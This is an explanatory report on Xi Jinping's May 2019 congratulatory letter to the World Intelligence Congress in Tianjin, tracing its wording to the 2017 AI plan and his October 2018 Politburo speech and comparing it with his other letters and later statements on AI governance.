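# Xi Jinping's letter to the 2019 World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin

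## What was the letter, and who read it out?

On 16 May 2019 Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party general secretary, sent a letter of congratulation to the third World Intelligence Congress, an artificial intelligence (AI) conference held in the northern city of Tianjin from 16 to 19 May. Li Hongzhong, the head of the Party in Tianjin, read the letter aloud at the opening ceremony, and Xinhua, the state news agency, reported it the same day. In a few sentences, Xi welcomed the guests, remarked on AI's far-reaching effects, stated what China wants from the technology and said he hoped the participants would cooperate.

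### The congress

Tianjin first held the congress in 2017. According to the congress's website, the Party's central leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, approved the 2019 session, and nine bodies organised it. These were the city government, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the ministries of science and of industry, the broadcasting and internet regulators, the national academies of sciences and of engineering, and the China Association for Science and Technology. UNESCO and the World Federation of Engineering Organizations supported the event. The World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which has the same English initials, is a separate event.

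In a press release of 22 May, the organisers claimed that the 2019 congress drew more than 1,450 delegates from 40 countries and regions, along with 245 organisations, including 38 of the world's top 500 companies (World Intelligence Congress, 2019). Zheng (2019), who covered the opening day for the state broadcaster CGTN in *World Intelligence Congress in N. China showcases latest trends*, wrote only of "hundreds". Other official totals are far higher, with nearly 10,000 people at the 2017 and 2018 sessions combined and, by the count in China Daily's *Spurring technological exchanges, innovations* (2023), more than 60,000 over the first six sessions. Those totals probably cover a wider group than delegates, so they are not evidence that attendance collapsed in 2019.

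Much of the event was a trade fair. Alongside the forums, it included an exhibition, contests for self-driving cars and underwater robots, and a regional round of the RoboCup robot football tournament. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei were among the commercial partners. At the close, Yao Laiying, a deputy mayor, announced that Tianjin had signed 126 agreements with universities and companies, representing an estimated investment of more than 108 billion yuan (about $15.6 billion). Before the congress opened and Xi's letter arrived, the organisers had already presented the event as a way of carrying out his earlier instructions for Tianjin and the plan to coordinate development across Beijing, Tianjin and the surrounding province of Hebei.

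In 2024 the event became the World Intelligence Expo, with Tianjin and the south-western city of Chongqing as joint hosts, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted in *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to World Intelligence Expo 2024* (2024).

### The opening ceremony

Li Hongzhong read out Xi's letter at the opening ceremony and then spoke on behalf of Tianjin. The ceremony was scheduled for 09:30 to 10:20 on 16 May at the Meijiang Convention and Exhibition Center. By 14:21, the China Daily website had published Xinhua's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to World Intelligence Congress* (2019), the basic public account of the letter in English.

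Li was secretary of the Tianjin Party committee, which placed him above the mayor, and a member of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen leaders at the top of the Party. Tsinghua University's *[Intelligence Congress] Exciting!*, a notice about one of the exhibition stands, lists both titles. Li toured that stand the same morning with Wan Gang, the chairman of the China Association for Science and Technology.

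In his speech, Li said that Tianjin would embrace a new era of intelligence, create an "intelligence-based economy", work more with other countries on AI and speed up the building of an "intelligent Tianjin". A fuller report in the next day's China Daily, *President stresses AI's role in growth* (Yang, Fan and Ouyang, 2019), lists the fields in which he wanted the city to use more AI: urban management, public services, transport and logistics, healthcare, and security. Li gives no figure or deadline in either report.

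In December 2018, before Xi's letter, Tianjin had published a three-year plan to become an AI innovation centre by 2020. The plan covered seven AI-related industries, including smart security, connected vehicles, industrial robots and "independent and controllable" information systems. Li's list overlaps with it on security and transport. He seems to have been restating policy that Tianjin had already adopted, and neither report gives any sign that Xi's letter had changed it. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, also spoke at the congress about national rules for AI.

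### The congratulatory letter as a form

A congratulatory letter (贺信, *hexin*) is an established type of Chinese official writing. A leader sends a short, formal message to an event or institution, usually someone reads it out at the opening, and Xinhua reports it. Xi sends many of these letters, and within about five months of the Tianjin letter he had written to at least four other technology events. The first was a big data expo in Guiyang that opened ten days later, on 26 May (Xinhua, *习近平向2019中国国际大数据产业博览会致贺信*, 2019). He wrote to the Smart China Expo in Chongqing in August, and in October to a science forum in Beijing (Chinese Academy of Engineering, *Xi sends congratulatory letter to world sci-tech development forum*, 2019) and an industrial internet summit in Shenyang.

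Xinhua's report on the Tianjin letter paraphrases it, so the skeleton of the form is easier to see in a letter whose full text is public. Xi (2015), in *国家主席习近平致2015世界机器人大会贺信*, addressed the World Robot Conference in Beijing in six short paragraphs:

1. Xi congratulates the conference on behalf of the Chinese government and people and in his own name, and welcomes the heads of international bodies, the experts and the entrepreneurs.
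2. He recalls some ancient machines: the water clock of Babylon, the automata of Greece and China's south-pointing chariot, a vehicle with a figure that kept pointing south as it turned.
3. He describes the state of the technology. The world stands where a new scientific revolution meets a new industrial one, and the rise of "intelligent industry", with robotics at its head, is a mark of the age.
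4. He gives China's position: robots and smart manufacturing are national priorities for innovation, and China is willing to cooperate more with scientists and companies abroad.
5. He quotes the theme of the conference and hopes that scientists and entrepreneurs of all countries will work together in its spirit.
6. He wishes the conference complete success.

He signed it as president of the People's Republic. His Party title does not appear.

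The Tianjin letter, as Xinhua reported it, follows the same order from the welcome to the hope. Xi tailored the welcome to the guests, who this time included winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The English report has no opening formula or closing wishes, but a news agency would cut those anyway. The passage on history seems to be optional, since the official summaries of Xi's letters to Shanghai in 2018 and Tianjin in 2019 don't include one.

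Letters of this kind follow a regular form, which limits what a reader can infer from any one sentence. They need a line on the importance of the technology and another on China's regard for it, whatever the technology is. In Tianjin, Xi wrote that China attaches high importance to innovative development. Five months later, he told the Shenyang summit that China attaches great importance to the innovative development of the industrial internet, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to Industrial Internet Global Summit* (2019). The phrase alone is therefore poor evidence that AI had risen or fallen on Xi's agenda. Departures from the pattern are better evidence, as are words he had used about AI elsewhere.

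The letters give officials a text to cite. At the 2015 robot conference, the organisers first had the letter read out, along with a written instruction from the premier, Li Keqiang. Vice President Li Yuanchao then gave a speech, *国家副主席李源潮在2015世界机器人大会上的致辞* (2015), in which he quoted Xi's sentence on intelligent industry, called it important guidance for robot research and the robot industry, and made four policy points of his own. Later speakers did much the same. In Tianjin in 2024, the city's Party secretary promised to study and implement the "spirit" of that year's letter before he turned to computing power, chips and connected cars.

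### The choice of reader

Like Li Hongzhong, other Party secretaries have read out Xi's letters to similar events in their cities. Li Qiang, then the Party secretary of Shanghai, read Xi's letter to the first World Artificial Intelligence Conference there in September 2018. Chen Min'er, a later Party secretary of Tianjin, read the letter to the 2024 expo, according to *习近平向2024世界智能产业博览会致贺信* (2024), a report on the Tianjin news site 北方网.

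On 26 August 2019, three months after the Tianjin congress, Vice Premier Liu He read Xi's letter to the Smart China Expo in Chongqing. This does not necessarily mean that Beijing considered the expo more important than the Tianjin congress. *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter to 2018 World Artificial Intelligence* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2018) records that Liu He also attended the Shanghai event and gave a speech, but Li Qiang read the letter there. *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world*, a China Daily report (He, 2018), describes the same roles. A city secretary may therefore read the letter even when a central government official is present. Party rank does not explain the difference either, because Li Qiang, Li Hongzhong and Liu He all sat on the Politburo.

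The officials who read out Xi's letters at events outside AI also vary, sometimes with the subject. Li Shulei, the head of the Party's propaganda department, read one to a cultural forum, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *Xi stresses cultural advancement in letter to forum*. Vice Premier He Lifeng read one in September 2025 at an investment fair in Xiamen, which Xinhua covered in *The 25th China International Fair for Investment and Trade Opens* (2025). The official reports give the reader's name and titles but do not explain why that person was chosen.

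The choice of reader affected the speech that followed, since in all these cases the reader also addressed the meeting. In Tianjin the audience heard about the city's plans. In Chongqing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *Chinese vice premier stresses promoting healthy development of intelligent industry* (2019), Liu He spoke for the national government. He asked the industry to balance efficiency against jobs, protect privacy and hold to an ethical "bottom line", and he said that China opposed any escalation of the trade war with the United States. A city secretary is unlikely to have used a local opening ceremony to comment on the trade war. The choice of reader is therefore some evidence of the kind of occasion the authorities wanted, but little evidence of the letter's standing.

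Xi's own presence is a much clearer sign of priority. He sent the Shanghai conference a letter in 2018, then attended it for the first time in July 2026 and gave the keynote address. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, took this as a sign of AI's growing strategic importance to China.

### The policy background

By May 2019 China had had a national AI strategy for almost two years. The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan) on 20 July 2017. The official term "new-generation AI" (新一代人工智能), which Xi used in the Tianjin letter, comes from this plan. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) is an English version of it. The drafters conceded that China still trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. By 2020 they wanted China to keep pace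 with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 it was to make major breakthroughs in theory, lead the world in some applications and have a core industry of more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it was to be the world's primary AI innovation centre, with a core industry of more than 1 trillion yuan. Each step also had a legal goal, from first ethical norms in some areas by 2020 to a more complete body of AI law by 2030.

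Xi had also spoken at length on AI inside the Party, at a Politburo study session on 31 October 2018. At these sessions an outside expert lectures the Politburo on one subject, the members discuss it and the general secretary gives a speech. Under Xi they have taken place roughly every six weeks, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The lecturer in 2018 was Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who also sat on the committee advising on the 2017 AI plan. Observers disagree about how much the leaders learn. The Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) describes the sessions as a way to gather expert advice, refine thinking and align the Party's position. The East Asian Institute's *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020) says that under Xi they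 are turning into a venue for policy signalling, or even a "political charade". On either view, officials can learn from Xi's speech what the leadership wants. The Politburo did not hold another session on AI until April 2025, so in May 2019 the October speech was the fullest guide officials had to Xi's thinking on AI. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) carries Xinhua's long summary of the speech.

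## What did the letter say about AI development, and where did the wording come from?

The main passage of the letter is three sentences long, about 170 Chinese characters. Most of its wording comes from Xi's speech at the Politburo study session on 31 October 2018. *习近平关于科技创新重要论述摘编* (2023), a collection of excerpts from Xi's statements on science and innovation, contains the Chinese text of the passage. The 市科技系统主题教育领导小组办公室, an office in a city's science administration, compiled the collection for a Party study campaign.

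The compilers left out the greeting and the closing appeal, so this report relies on Xinhua's English paraphrase for those parts. The rest comes from a local office's reprint, made four years later. That is not an ideal source, but everything Xinhua reported in English from this passage on the day has a counterpart in the Chinese.

### The main passage

Xi opened by saying that a new round of scientific and technological revolution and industrial transformation, led by AI, was on the rise and far from its peak. He had already spoken of a "new round" of revolution to the Politburo in September 2013, but then he described the change as still gestating and credited it to advances in many fields, from information and biology to energy and materials. Three months after the Tianjin letter, he made a weaker claim about AI to the Smart China Expo, naming it alongside the internet and big data as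 representative technologies of the time.

He then wrote that AI, driven by the mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks and brain science, was showing five "new features" (新特征). He said it was also having major and far-reaching effects on economic development, social progress and global governance.

In the rest of the passage, Xi wrote that China attaches great importance to innovative development and treats new-generation AI as a driving force (驱动力量) for leapfrog development in science and technology, industrial upgrading and an overall leap in productive forces. "Leapfrog development" (跨越发展) means advancing by skipping stages that other countries went through. "Productive forces" is the Marxist term for a society's labour, tools and technical knowledge.

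Xi ended the passage with the goal of "high-quality development" (高质量发展), the leadership's term for growth that comes more from efficiency and innovation than from sheer expansion. In the 2018 speech, he had told the Politburo that the economy was leaving its period of high-speed growth and that AI could help raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The letter uses the slogan without this explanation, and the passage contains no target, date or sum of money.

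Xi also reused a phrase in the letter's closing appeal, which, according to Xinhua, expressed hope that the participants would promote the "healthy development" of new-generation AI. In October 2018, he had asked officials to promote the healthy development of "our country's" new-generation AI.

### The five "new features"

The list of features comes from the 2017 AI plan. In the translation by Creemers and colleagues, the plan lists five fields of research immediately after the features and in the same order, which helps clarify what the features mean.

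- Deep learning (深度学习) is the method behind much of the progress in AI during the 2010s. Engineers train a network of simple computing units, arranged in many layers, on large numbers of examples, and the network picks up patterns for which nobody has written rules. The matching field in the plan is learning driven by big data.
- Cross-domain integration (跨界融合) is vaguer. The matching field is "cross-media" processing, in which one system handles text, images and sound together. But officials also use the term for the merging of AI with other disciplines and industries. DigiChina translates it as "interdisciplinary convergence", and elsewhere in the 2018 speech Xi applied the same four characters to the economy.
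- Human-machine collaboration (人机协同) means that people and machines share a task. Software might mark suspicious spots on a medical scan, for example, and leave a doctor to decide what they are.
- Open swarm intelligence (群智开放) refers to large numbers of people or machines that work on a problem together over a network which others can join. It has no settled English equivalent. Creemers and colleagues have "the opening of swarm intelligence" and DigiChina has "group intelligence development".
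- Autonomous control (自主操控) refers to machines that steer themselves, such as driverless cars, drones and the underwater robots that competed in Tianjin that week.

The Chinese for autonomous control is easy to confuse with 自主可控, "independent and controllable", the slogan for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Xi used that slogan on a visit to the appliance maker Gree nine days before the study session. Autonomous control in the list is a technical feature and concerns neither self-reliance nor whether people can keep AI under control.

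Of the five, only deep learning is a standard name for a technique. The others describe ways of combining or using techniques and are broad enough to cover many products. The "new" features were nearly two years old when Li Hongzhong read them out, and the items and their order had not changed.

### From the plan to the speech to the letter

The table sets the letter beside the two earlier texts.

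| | 2017 AI plan | Speech, 31 October 2018 | Tianjin letter, 16 May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives AI | Mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks, brain science; also strong economic and social demand | The same five technologies; no mention of demand | As in the speech |
| Pace | AI's development "has accelerated" | The same | Absent |
| New features | Deep learning, cross-domain integration, human-machine collaboration, open swarm intelligence, autonomous control | The same five | The same five |
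| What AI affects | Not in this sentence; a later paragraph on risks lists government, economic security, social stability and global governance | Economic development, social progress, the international political and economic landscape | Economic development, social progress, global governance |
| What AI is | A "strategic technology", a "new engine" of the economy and the "core driving force" of industrial change | A strategic technology, a strategic lever and a strategic resource; also an important driving force | A driving force |
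| Competition | A "new focus of international competition", in which China must seize the initiative | AI as a means of winning the initiative in global technological competition | Absent |

Xi's drafters evidently worked from the speech and not directly from the plan. The plan attributes AI's rise partly to economic and social demand, which both the speech and the letter omit. The speech and the letter also follow the five features with a clause on what AI affects, and the plan has no equivalent clause at that point.

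Xi did not take this wording from his previous letter to an AI conference, which he wrote to the Shanghai conference six weeks before the speech. In that letter he wrote that AI was giving the economy new momentum and changing how people work and live, but he included neither the list of features nor the clause on AI's effects.

On the same day as the Tianjin letter, Xi wrote to an international conference on AI and education, drawing on a different part of the October speech. He told the educators that humanity was entering an intelligent age of human-machine collaboration, cross-domain integration, and joint creation and sharing. In the speech, he had used the same terms to describe the "intelligent economy" that he wanted China to build. The letters' drafters seem to have used the speech as a source of approved phrases on AI, choosing those that suited each event.

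The Tianjin letter differs little from the speech. In the speech, Xi called AI a "strategic technology" with a "lead goose" effect (头雁效应), meaning that progress in AI pulls other technologies along, as the bird at the front leads a flock. He also called AI development an important strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition, and an important strategic resource for China's leapfrog development, industrial upgrading and leap in productive forces. The letter omits the goose image and the word "strategic", which Xi had used three times in this part of the speech.

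The original sentence described both a lever and a strategic resource. The drafters deleted the part about the lever, which concerned competition, and kept the rest almost word for word, changing "strategic resource" to "driving force".

"Driving force" sounds less possessive than "resource", because a state can hold a resource and deny it to others. But the change of noun is no evidence that Xi had changed his mind about what AI was for. He had also called AI an important driving force in the same speech, and he used the label again in his 2024 letter to the World Intelligence Expo, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported.

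The drafters also replaced the "international political and economic landscape" (国际政治经济格局), meaning the distribution of power and wealth among states, with "global governance" (全球治理), the rules and institutions through which states deal with common problems. The 2017 plan had already included global governance among the things that AI would affect, so the change does not by itself show a new interest in governance.

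### Softer words for foreign guests?

The drafters may have toned the text down because foreigners would hear it. The congress website had announced guests from more than 30 countries and regions, and Xi's greeting included "renowned international entrepreneurs". It would have been awkward to tell them, at an event meant to attract investment and partners, that AI was China's means of winning a global competition.

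Xi's other statements in the 2023 collection suggest that the form of a congratulatory letter did not rule out competitive language. In November 2019, he sent a short letter to the Chinese Academy of Sciences for its seventieth anniversary, urging it to seize "strategic opportunities" and the "commanding heights" of science and technology. The collection also has excerpts from nearly twenty letters that he sent to international events between August 2018 and October 2019. He does not speak of winning a competition against other countries in any of those excerpts.

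Xi still used competitive language with domestic audiences. Four days after the Tianjin letter, on a visit to a rare-earth company in Jiangxi province, he talked of seizing the commanding heights of industry and called rare earths an important "strategic resource", a term his drafters had removed from the letter's passage on AI. That October he told a Politburo study session on blockchain that China should take the lead in theory, occupy the commanding heights of innovation and gain more power to set international rules.

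This is fairly good evidence about the missing line on competition, but weaker evidence about the other changes, which have other plausible explanations.

Some of the differences between the 2018 speech and the letter are due to length. The excerpts from the speech fill about three pages of the collection, while the letter is a single paragraph. The lead goose image was probably cut for this reason, since it describes how one technology pulls others along and has little to do with foreign rivals. But length cannot explain the change from "strategic resource" to "driving force", because both terms have four characters in Chinese.

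Drafters may have chosen "global governance" for its sound. In Chinese, "economic development", "social progress" and "global governance" have four characters each and make an even series when read aloud, while the phrase about the international landscape has eight. Xi repeated the new series in August in his letter to the Smart China Expo, as China Daily (2019) reported. In his letter to the Guiyang big data expo, the last item was "people's lives", so drafters apparently felt free to vary the series.

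Xi used both "landscape" and "strategic" when addressing foreign audiences. In September 2018 he wrote to an international conference on public science literacy that the technological revolution was affecting the landscape of world development. In October 2019 he described the ocean as a strategic area for high-quality development in a letter to a marine economy expo. He also sometimes used "global governance" critically. In his November 2018 letter to the World Internet Conference, he called for a "more just and reasonable" system of global internet governance, which implies that the existing one falls short.

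The differences might also reflect a different drafter's tastes. Xinhua and the compilers of the collection do not name a drafter. So many phrases are identical that whoever wrote the letter must have had the speech to hand, and a change of drafter would not explain why the letter dropped only the competitive half of a sentence from the speech.

The drafters most likely left out the line on competition out of tact, as was normal in letters to international events. They were not hiding anything, because an English translation of the 2017 plan, with its paragraph on international competition, had been online since August 2017. They also kept the phrase "leapfrog development" in the Chinese text, and would probably have cut it if they had wanted to remove every trace of rivalry.

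### The English report

The Chinese text refers to leapfrog development in science and technology and an overall leap in productive forces. Xinhua's English report translated these as "scientific and technological development" and "increasing productivity". China Daily (Yang et al.) came closer to the second phrase with "major productivity improvements", but it also omitted "leapfrog" and wrote only "development".

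Xinhua's English editors also made larger cuts, leaving out the opening sentence about the AI-led revolution, the five technologies that drive AI, and all five of its new features. Their account starts with AI's effects on the economy, society and global governance, then goes straight to China's policy.

Two word choices are too little to show that the editors were again softening the text for foreigners, although both of the weaker translations lose the idea of a sudden jump. The same editors translated the clause on industrial upgrading literally. They also cut a list of technical features, which contained nothing to soften, and a news agency has an ordinary reason to drop a phrase like "open swarm intelligence" from a report of a few paragraphs.

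The cuts matter more to anyone tracing the letter's sources. The list of five features is the clearest sign that Xi was repeating his Politburo speech, which had itself repeated the 2017 plan. The English version omits the list, so it reads like a general remark about a promising technology.

In its closing press release, the World Intelligence Congress put quotation marks around the sentence on innovative development, but the wording matches Xinhua's English paraphrase. English readers could easily mistake it for an exact translation of what Xi had written.

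## What did the letter say about international cooperation and about AI's legal, ethical and social problems?

Xi made one appeal for cooperation in the Tianjin letter. According to Xinhua, he hoped that the guests would exchange views, build consensus and cooperate more to promote the "healthy development" of new-generation AI. The published parts of the letter do not mention legal problems, ethical problems or harm to society. Xi had raised all of these in the previous eight months, once in a letter to another AI conference.

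### The appeal for cooperation

Three other accounts add a little to Xinhua's version of the closing lines. In CGTN's *Xi calls for cultivation of more high-end AI talents* (2019), Xi describes the congress as a platform for exchange, cooperation and sharing in AI technology. The organisers write on the World Intelligence Congress website that he proposed an "all-win platform" and wanted AI to "better benefit the people of all countries". Zheng mentions a hope that scientists and people in the industry would "join hands" for the same purpose. Xi therefore probably called the congress a meeting place, asked the guests to work together there, and ended with the benefit to all countries. Neither cooperation between governments nor common rules appears in any of the accounts.

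Xi had gone further in the Shanghai letter of September 2018, which the 2023 collection of his statements on science quotes at length. He wrote that both the opportunities and the problems of AI required all countries to deepen their cooperation and explore them together. He said China was willing to promote development, protect security and share results with other countries, and to work with them on technology exchange, data sharing and markets for applications. He addressed the guests only in the last sentence, appealing for exchange and consensus much as he later did in the Tianjin letter.

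Xi's letters to these events often include an offer that begins "China is willing" (中国愿). He made one to the AI and education conference in Beijing on the same day as the Tianjin letter, one to the Guiyang big data expo ten days later and one to the Smart China Expo in August. The CGTN article suggests that the Tianjin letter had no such offer, though it may have included one in an unpublished line. The article covers both letters of 16 May and reports China's offer to work with other countries on AI in education, but from the closing part of the Tianjin letter it reports only the line about a platform.

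The missing offer is weak evidence that Xi was reluctant to cooperate, given what he wrote to Beijing that day. The collection's excerpt from his October 2019 letter to the World Internet Conference has no such offer either, although in it he calls for all countries to govern cyberspace together.

### Law, ethics and social effects

Xi did not name any harmful effects of AI. He mentioned "global governance" as something that AI was changing, not as a call for rules on AI.

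"Healthy development" is the closest the letter comes to mentioning regulation, but the phrase is too common to count as a statement on law or ethics. In his speech to the Politburo in October 2018, Xi had asked for laws, institutions and ethical standards to "guarantee the healthy development" of AI, and DigiChina put the phrase in the headline of its translation. An official who knew the speech might have heard a hint of regulation when Li Hongzhong read the letter out. But Xi had used the phrase more loosely in his August 2018 letter to the first Smart China Expo, where he wrote that China would work with other countries for the healthy development of the digital economy. The published text of that letter mentions no risks.

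The collection leaves out the end of the Tianjin letter, but the missing part is unlikely to have included a sentence on AI's problems. Xi named such problems in his letters to Shanghai and Guiyang, and both the collection and the English news reports kept those sentences. Xinhua, China Daily, CGTN and the organisers would all have had to omit a similar sentence from the Tianjin letter. The organisers had little reason to omit it because, according to Zheng, that year's congress paid "great attention" to ethics and regulation.

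### What Xi had said in Shanghai and to the Politburo

In the Shanghai letter, Xi wrote that AI raised new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and government. He did not specify the issues. His term for them, 新课题, is neutral and can also mean new topics for study.

The last item in the list, 政府治理, refers to how governments do their own work. Xinhua's *China willing to share opportunities in digital economy* (2018) translates it as "governance", which a present-day reader will probably take to mean the governance of AI. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization used the clumsier but more accurate "government governance".

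Six weeks later Xi went into much more detail with the Politburo. He said AI, like other technologies, was a "double-edged sword" (双刃剑). Because the technology was uncertain and its uses were so broad, it might change the structure of employment, disrupt the law and social ethics, invade personal privacy and challenge international norms. He cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that the rise of powerful AI could be the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. He said China had to prepare early and make sure that AI was "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The word translated as "safe" (安全) covers both safety and security. "Controllable" here refers to control over the technology itself, unlike in the slogan about independence from foreign suppliers.

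Xi also criticised China's own preparations. Research on AI safety was still relatively weak, he said, and policy and law lagged behind. He wanted several things done:

- a system for supervising AI and assessing its safety, with monitoring and early warning;
- studies of what AI could do to national security and state secrets;
- research by people from many disciplines on the legal, ethical and social issues;
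- laws, institutions and ethical standards to go with it.

State security is prominent in this list, so the speech does not fit neatly under the heading of AI ethics.

The wording of the warning depends on the source. The double-edged sword and the reference to Hawking appear in the 2023 collection. Yang Xiujun's 2024 survey of Xi's statements on AI, *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略*, quotes the speech from the People's Daily of 1 November 2018. In that milder version, Xi asks officials to assess and prevent "potential risks" and to protect the people's interests and national security. In both versions, he calls for the study of legal, ethical and social issues. The sharper remarks may not have been public when the congress met in Tianjin, in which case most of the audience would have known only the milder text.

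In January 2019, before he wrote to the Tianjin congress, Xi again asked officials for laws on AI. He told provincial and ministerial leaders at a seminar on preventing major risks that China should speed up legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, drones and service robots.

### Why the Tianjin letter leaves the problems out

Tact towards foreign guests probably explains why the letter has no line on competition, but not why it leaves out AI's legal, ethical and social problems. The Shanghai conference had guests from nearly 40 countries and regions, and Xi still raised problems with law, jobs and ethics in his letter to it. He did something similar in Guiyang ten days after the Tianjin letter, writing, according to Xinhua, that countries needed to cooperate and "properly address the legal, security and governance challenges" of big data. These are three of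 the five fields from the Shanghai letter, without employment and ethics, and this time he called them challenges (挑战).

Lack of space is no better as a reason, because in Shanghai Xi had needed only part of a sentence.

Between August 2018 and August 2019 Xi wrote to at least six events on AI, big data or "smart" industry: two in Chongqing and one each in Shanghai, Tianjin, Beijing and Guiyang. He named legal or social problems only in the letters to Shanghai and Guiyang. His letter to the educators in Beijing had a social aim, to make education more open and "equal", but according to CGTN's account he did not warn them of any danger from AI. The Tianjin letter's omission of these problems was therefore not unusual, and it does not show that Xi had lost interest in the risks.

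The drafters may also have left the subject to the officials who spoke after the letter. In Tianjin, the science minister spoke about law and ethics. At the Smart China Expo in August 2019, Xi named no problems, and Vice Premier Liu He spoke about jobs, privacy and ethics. In Shanghai, Xi raised the problems in his letter, while Liu, according to the Shanghai commission's summary of his speech, focused on demand-led development, basic research and training. Three events are too few to establish a practice, and the summaries of the speeches are short, but this explanation fits what is known about all three.

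### What others said in Tianjin

In a keynote speech, the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said that China was drafting regulations and standards for AI and would publish them soon, Yang and colleagues reported in China Daily. He also wanted breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies, and wider use of AI in industry. In particular, he added, China needed to strengthen international cooperation on the governance of AI, including laws and regulations, ethical norms and international rules. Xi's appeal to the guests did not specify what they should cooperate on, beyond healthy development, so of the two men only Wang is on record as connecting cooperation with rules for AI.

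Others at the congress raised the same concerns. Thomas Reichert, a senior partner at the Boston Consulting Group, one of the event's commercial partners, told CGTN that AI could be misused and encouraged companies and governments to discuss how to govern it. In *Hao Ping: Integrating Science and Humanity*, Fang (2019) reports that Hao, the president of Peking University, found Hawking's warning that AI might end humanity too pessimistic, but took it as a reminder to regulate unpredictable technical progress. Fang adds that the university's law school had opened a centre for legal AI in 2017 and that its philosophers had worked on ethical standards for robots.

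A month later, in June 2019, a national expert committee published principles for the governance of new-generation AI (English version in Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2019). Their stated aims include balancing development with governance and ensuring the "safety, reliability and controllability" of AI. The first principle, "Harmony and Human-friendly", concerns the goal of AI development. The eighth calls for attention to future risks and for agile governance, in which officials adjust rules as the technology changes.

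These principles may have been part of what Wang had in mind when he promised new rules, but they are not regulations. They set out what "all stakeholders" in AI development should observe, which is closer to the ethical norms he had mentioned than to law.

The committee's preamble also reuses official vocabulary on AI. It opens with three of the five "new features" that Xi listed in the Tianjin letter, in the same order, and then mentions the healthy development of new-generation AI. The October speech contained all of this too, along with the demand for safe, reliable and controllable AI, which is absent from the published parts of the letter. The speech is therefore the more likely source, and there is no sign that the letter prompted the principles.

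In September 2019, Xi wrote in an instruction for China's cybersecurity week that the country should foster AI and other new technologies and also use laws, regulations and standards to guide their use. Xinhua reported the instruction from Tianjin, so a reader searching for Xi, Tianjin, AI and law in 2019 could easily mistake it for the letter to the congress.

### Other ways to confuse the texts

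The names of the two conferences are easy to confuse. Xi wrote to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and, eight months later, to the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin. Both letters mention new-generation AI and high-quality development, and at both events a city's Party secretary read out an appeal for exchange and consensus. Someone who remembers that Xi once wrote to an AI conference about law and ethics could therefore name the wrong city.

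The Tianjin letter repeats some wording from the October speech, so a reader may wrongly assume that it also repeats the speech's call for legal and ethical research.

Xi's remarks are also easy to confuse with Wang's. In the closing press release of the World Intelligence Congress, Xi's remarks and Wang's call for cooperation on laws and ethical norms are only two paragraphs apart. China Daily reported both men's remarks in one article, under a headline about the president. Both texts attribute the words correctly, but a short summary of either could mix up who said what.

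None of these accounts makes such a mistake. The section on ethical norms in Yang Xiujun's survey is based on the October 2018 speech and a 2021 Politburo meeting, and does not cite the Tianjin letter.

### Xi's later statements on AI

Xi's letters to these industry events did not change at once. In a September 2023 letter to the Smart China Expo, he named AI among several new technologies and wrote about digital industry and international cooperation. Xinhua's *习近平向2023中国国际智能产业博览会致贺信* (2023) does not mention AI's risks or governance.

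In June 2024, Xi wrote to the World Intelligence Expo, the successor to the Tianjin congress, that China was willing to deepen international cooperation on the "development and governance" of AI, 北方网 reported. The published parts of the 2019 letter include no such offer and no reference to governing AI. Xi still named no particular legal or ethical problem in the 2024 letter.

In 2019 Xi wrote to Tianjin that China attaches great importance to innovative development, and in 2024 he wrote that it attaches great importance to the development of AI. In 2025 he departed from the usual form by adding governance, telling the expo in Chongqing that China attaches great importance to "the development and governance of AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to the World Smart Industry Expo 2025*, 2025). Cao, Tan and Deng (2025) report in *Global cooperation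 in AI highlighted* that Xi also called for AI to be an international public good that benefits humanity.

Xi was more specific when he spoke in person in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he made a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance his title. He said that AI brought great opportunities as well as challenges to governance, and asked four questions: how people should get along with thinking machines, how they can ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance should adapt to the ethical challenges, and how everyone can have AI when the divide between those with and without it keeps widening. In 2018, he had mentioned security and ethics to the same conference only as items in a list.

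Xi repeated some of the terms he had used in 2018 and 2019: human-machine collaboration, cross-sector integration, and joint creation and sharing. He was also more specific about cooperation than in the Tianjin letter. The first of his four proposals, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), was to encourage open-source AI, openness, collaboration and sharing.

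The table lists the main texts by date. "Governance" here means the governance of AI, so remarks about AI's effect on global governance do not count.

| Text | Risk or governance? | What Xi said |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai letter, 17 September 2018 | Yes | AI raises new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and government |
| Politburo speech, 31 October 2018 | Yes | AI is a "double-edged sword"; China must study legal, ethical and social issues and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable |
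| Tianjin letter, 16 May 2019 | No, in the published parts | Participants should cooperate for AI's "healthy development" |
| Letter to the AI and education conference, Beijing, 16 May 2019 | No, in the published parts | China wants to train AI specialists and make education more open and equal |
| Letter to the big data expo, Guiyang, 26 May 2019 | Yes, about big data | Countries should deal with challenges in law, security and government |
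| Letter to the Smart China Expo, Chongqing, 26 August 2019 | No, in the published parts | China is willing to create an intelligent age with other countries and share the results |
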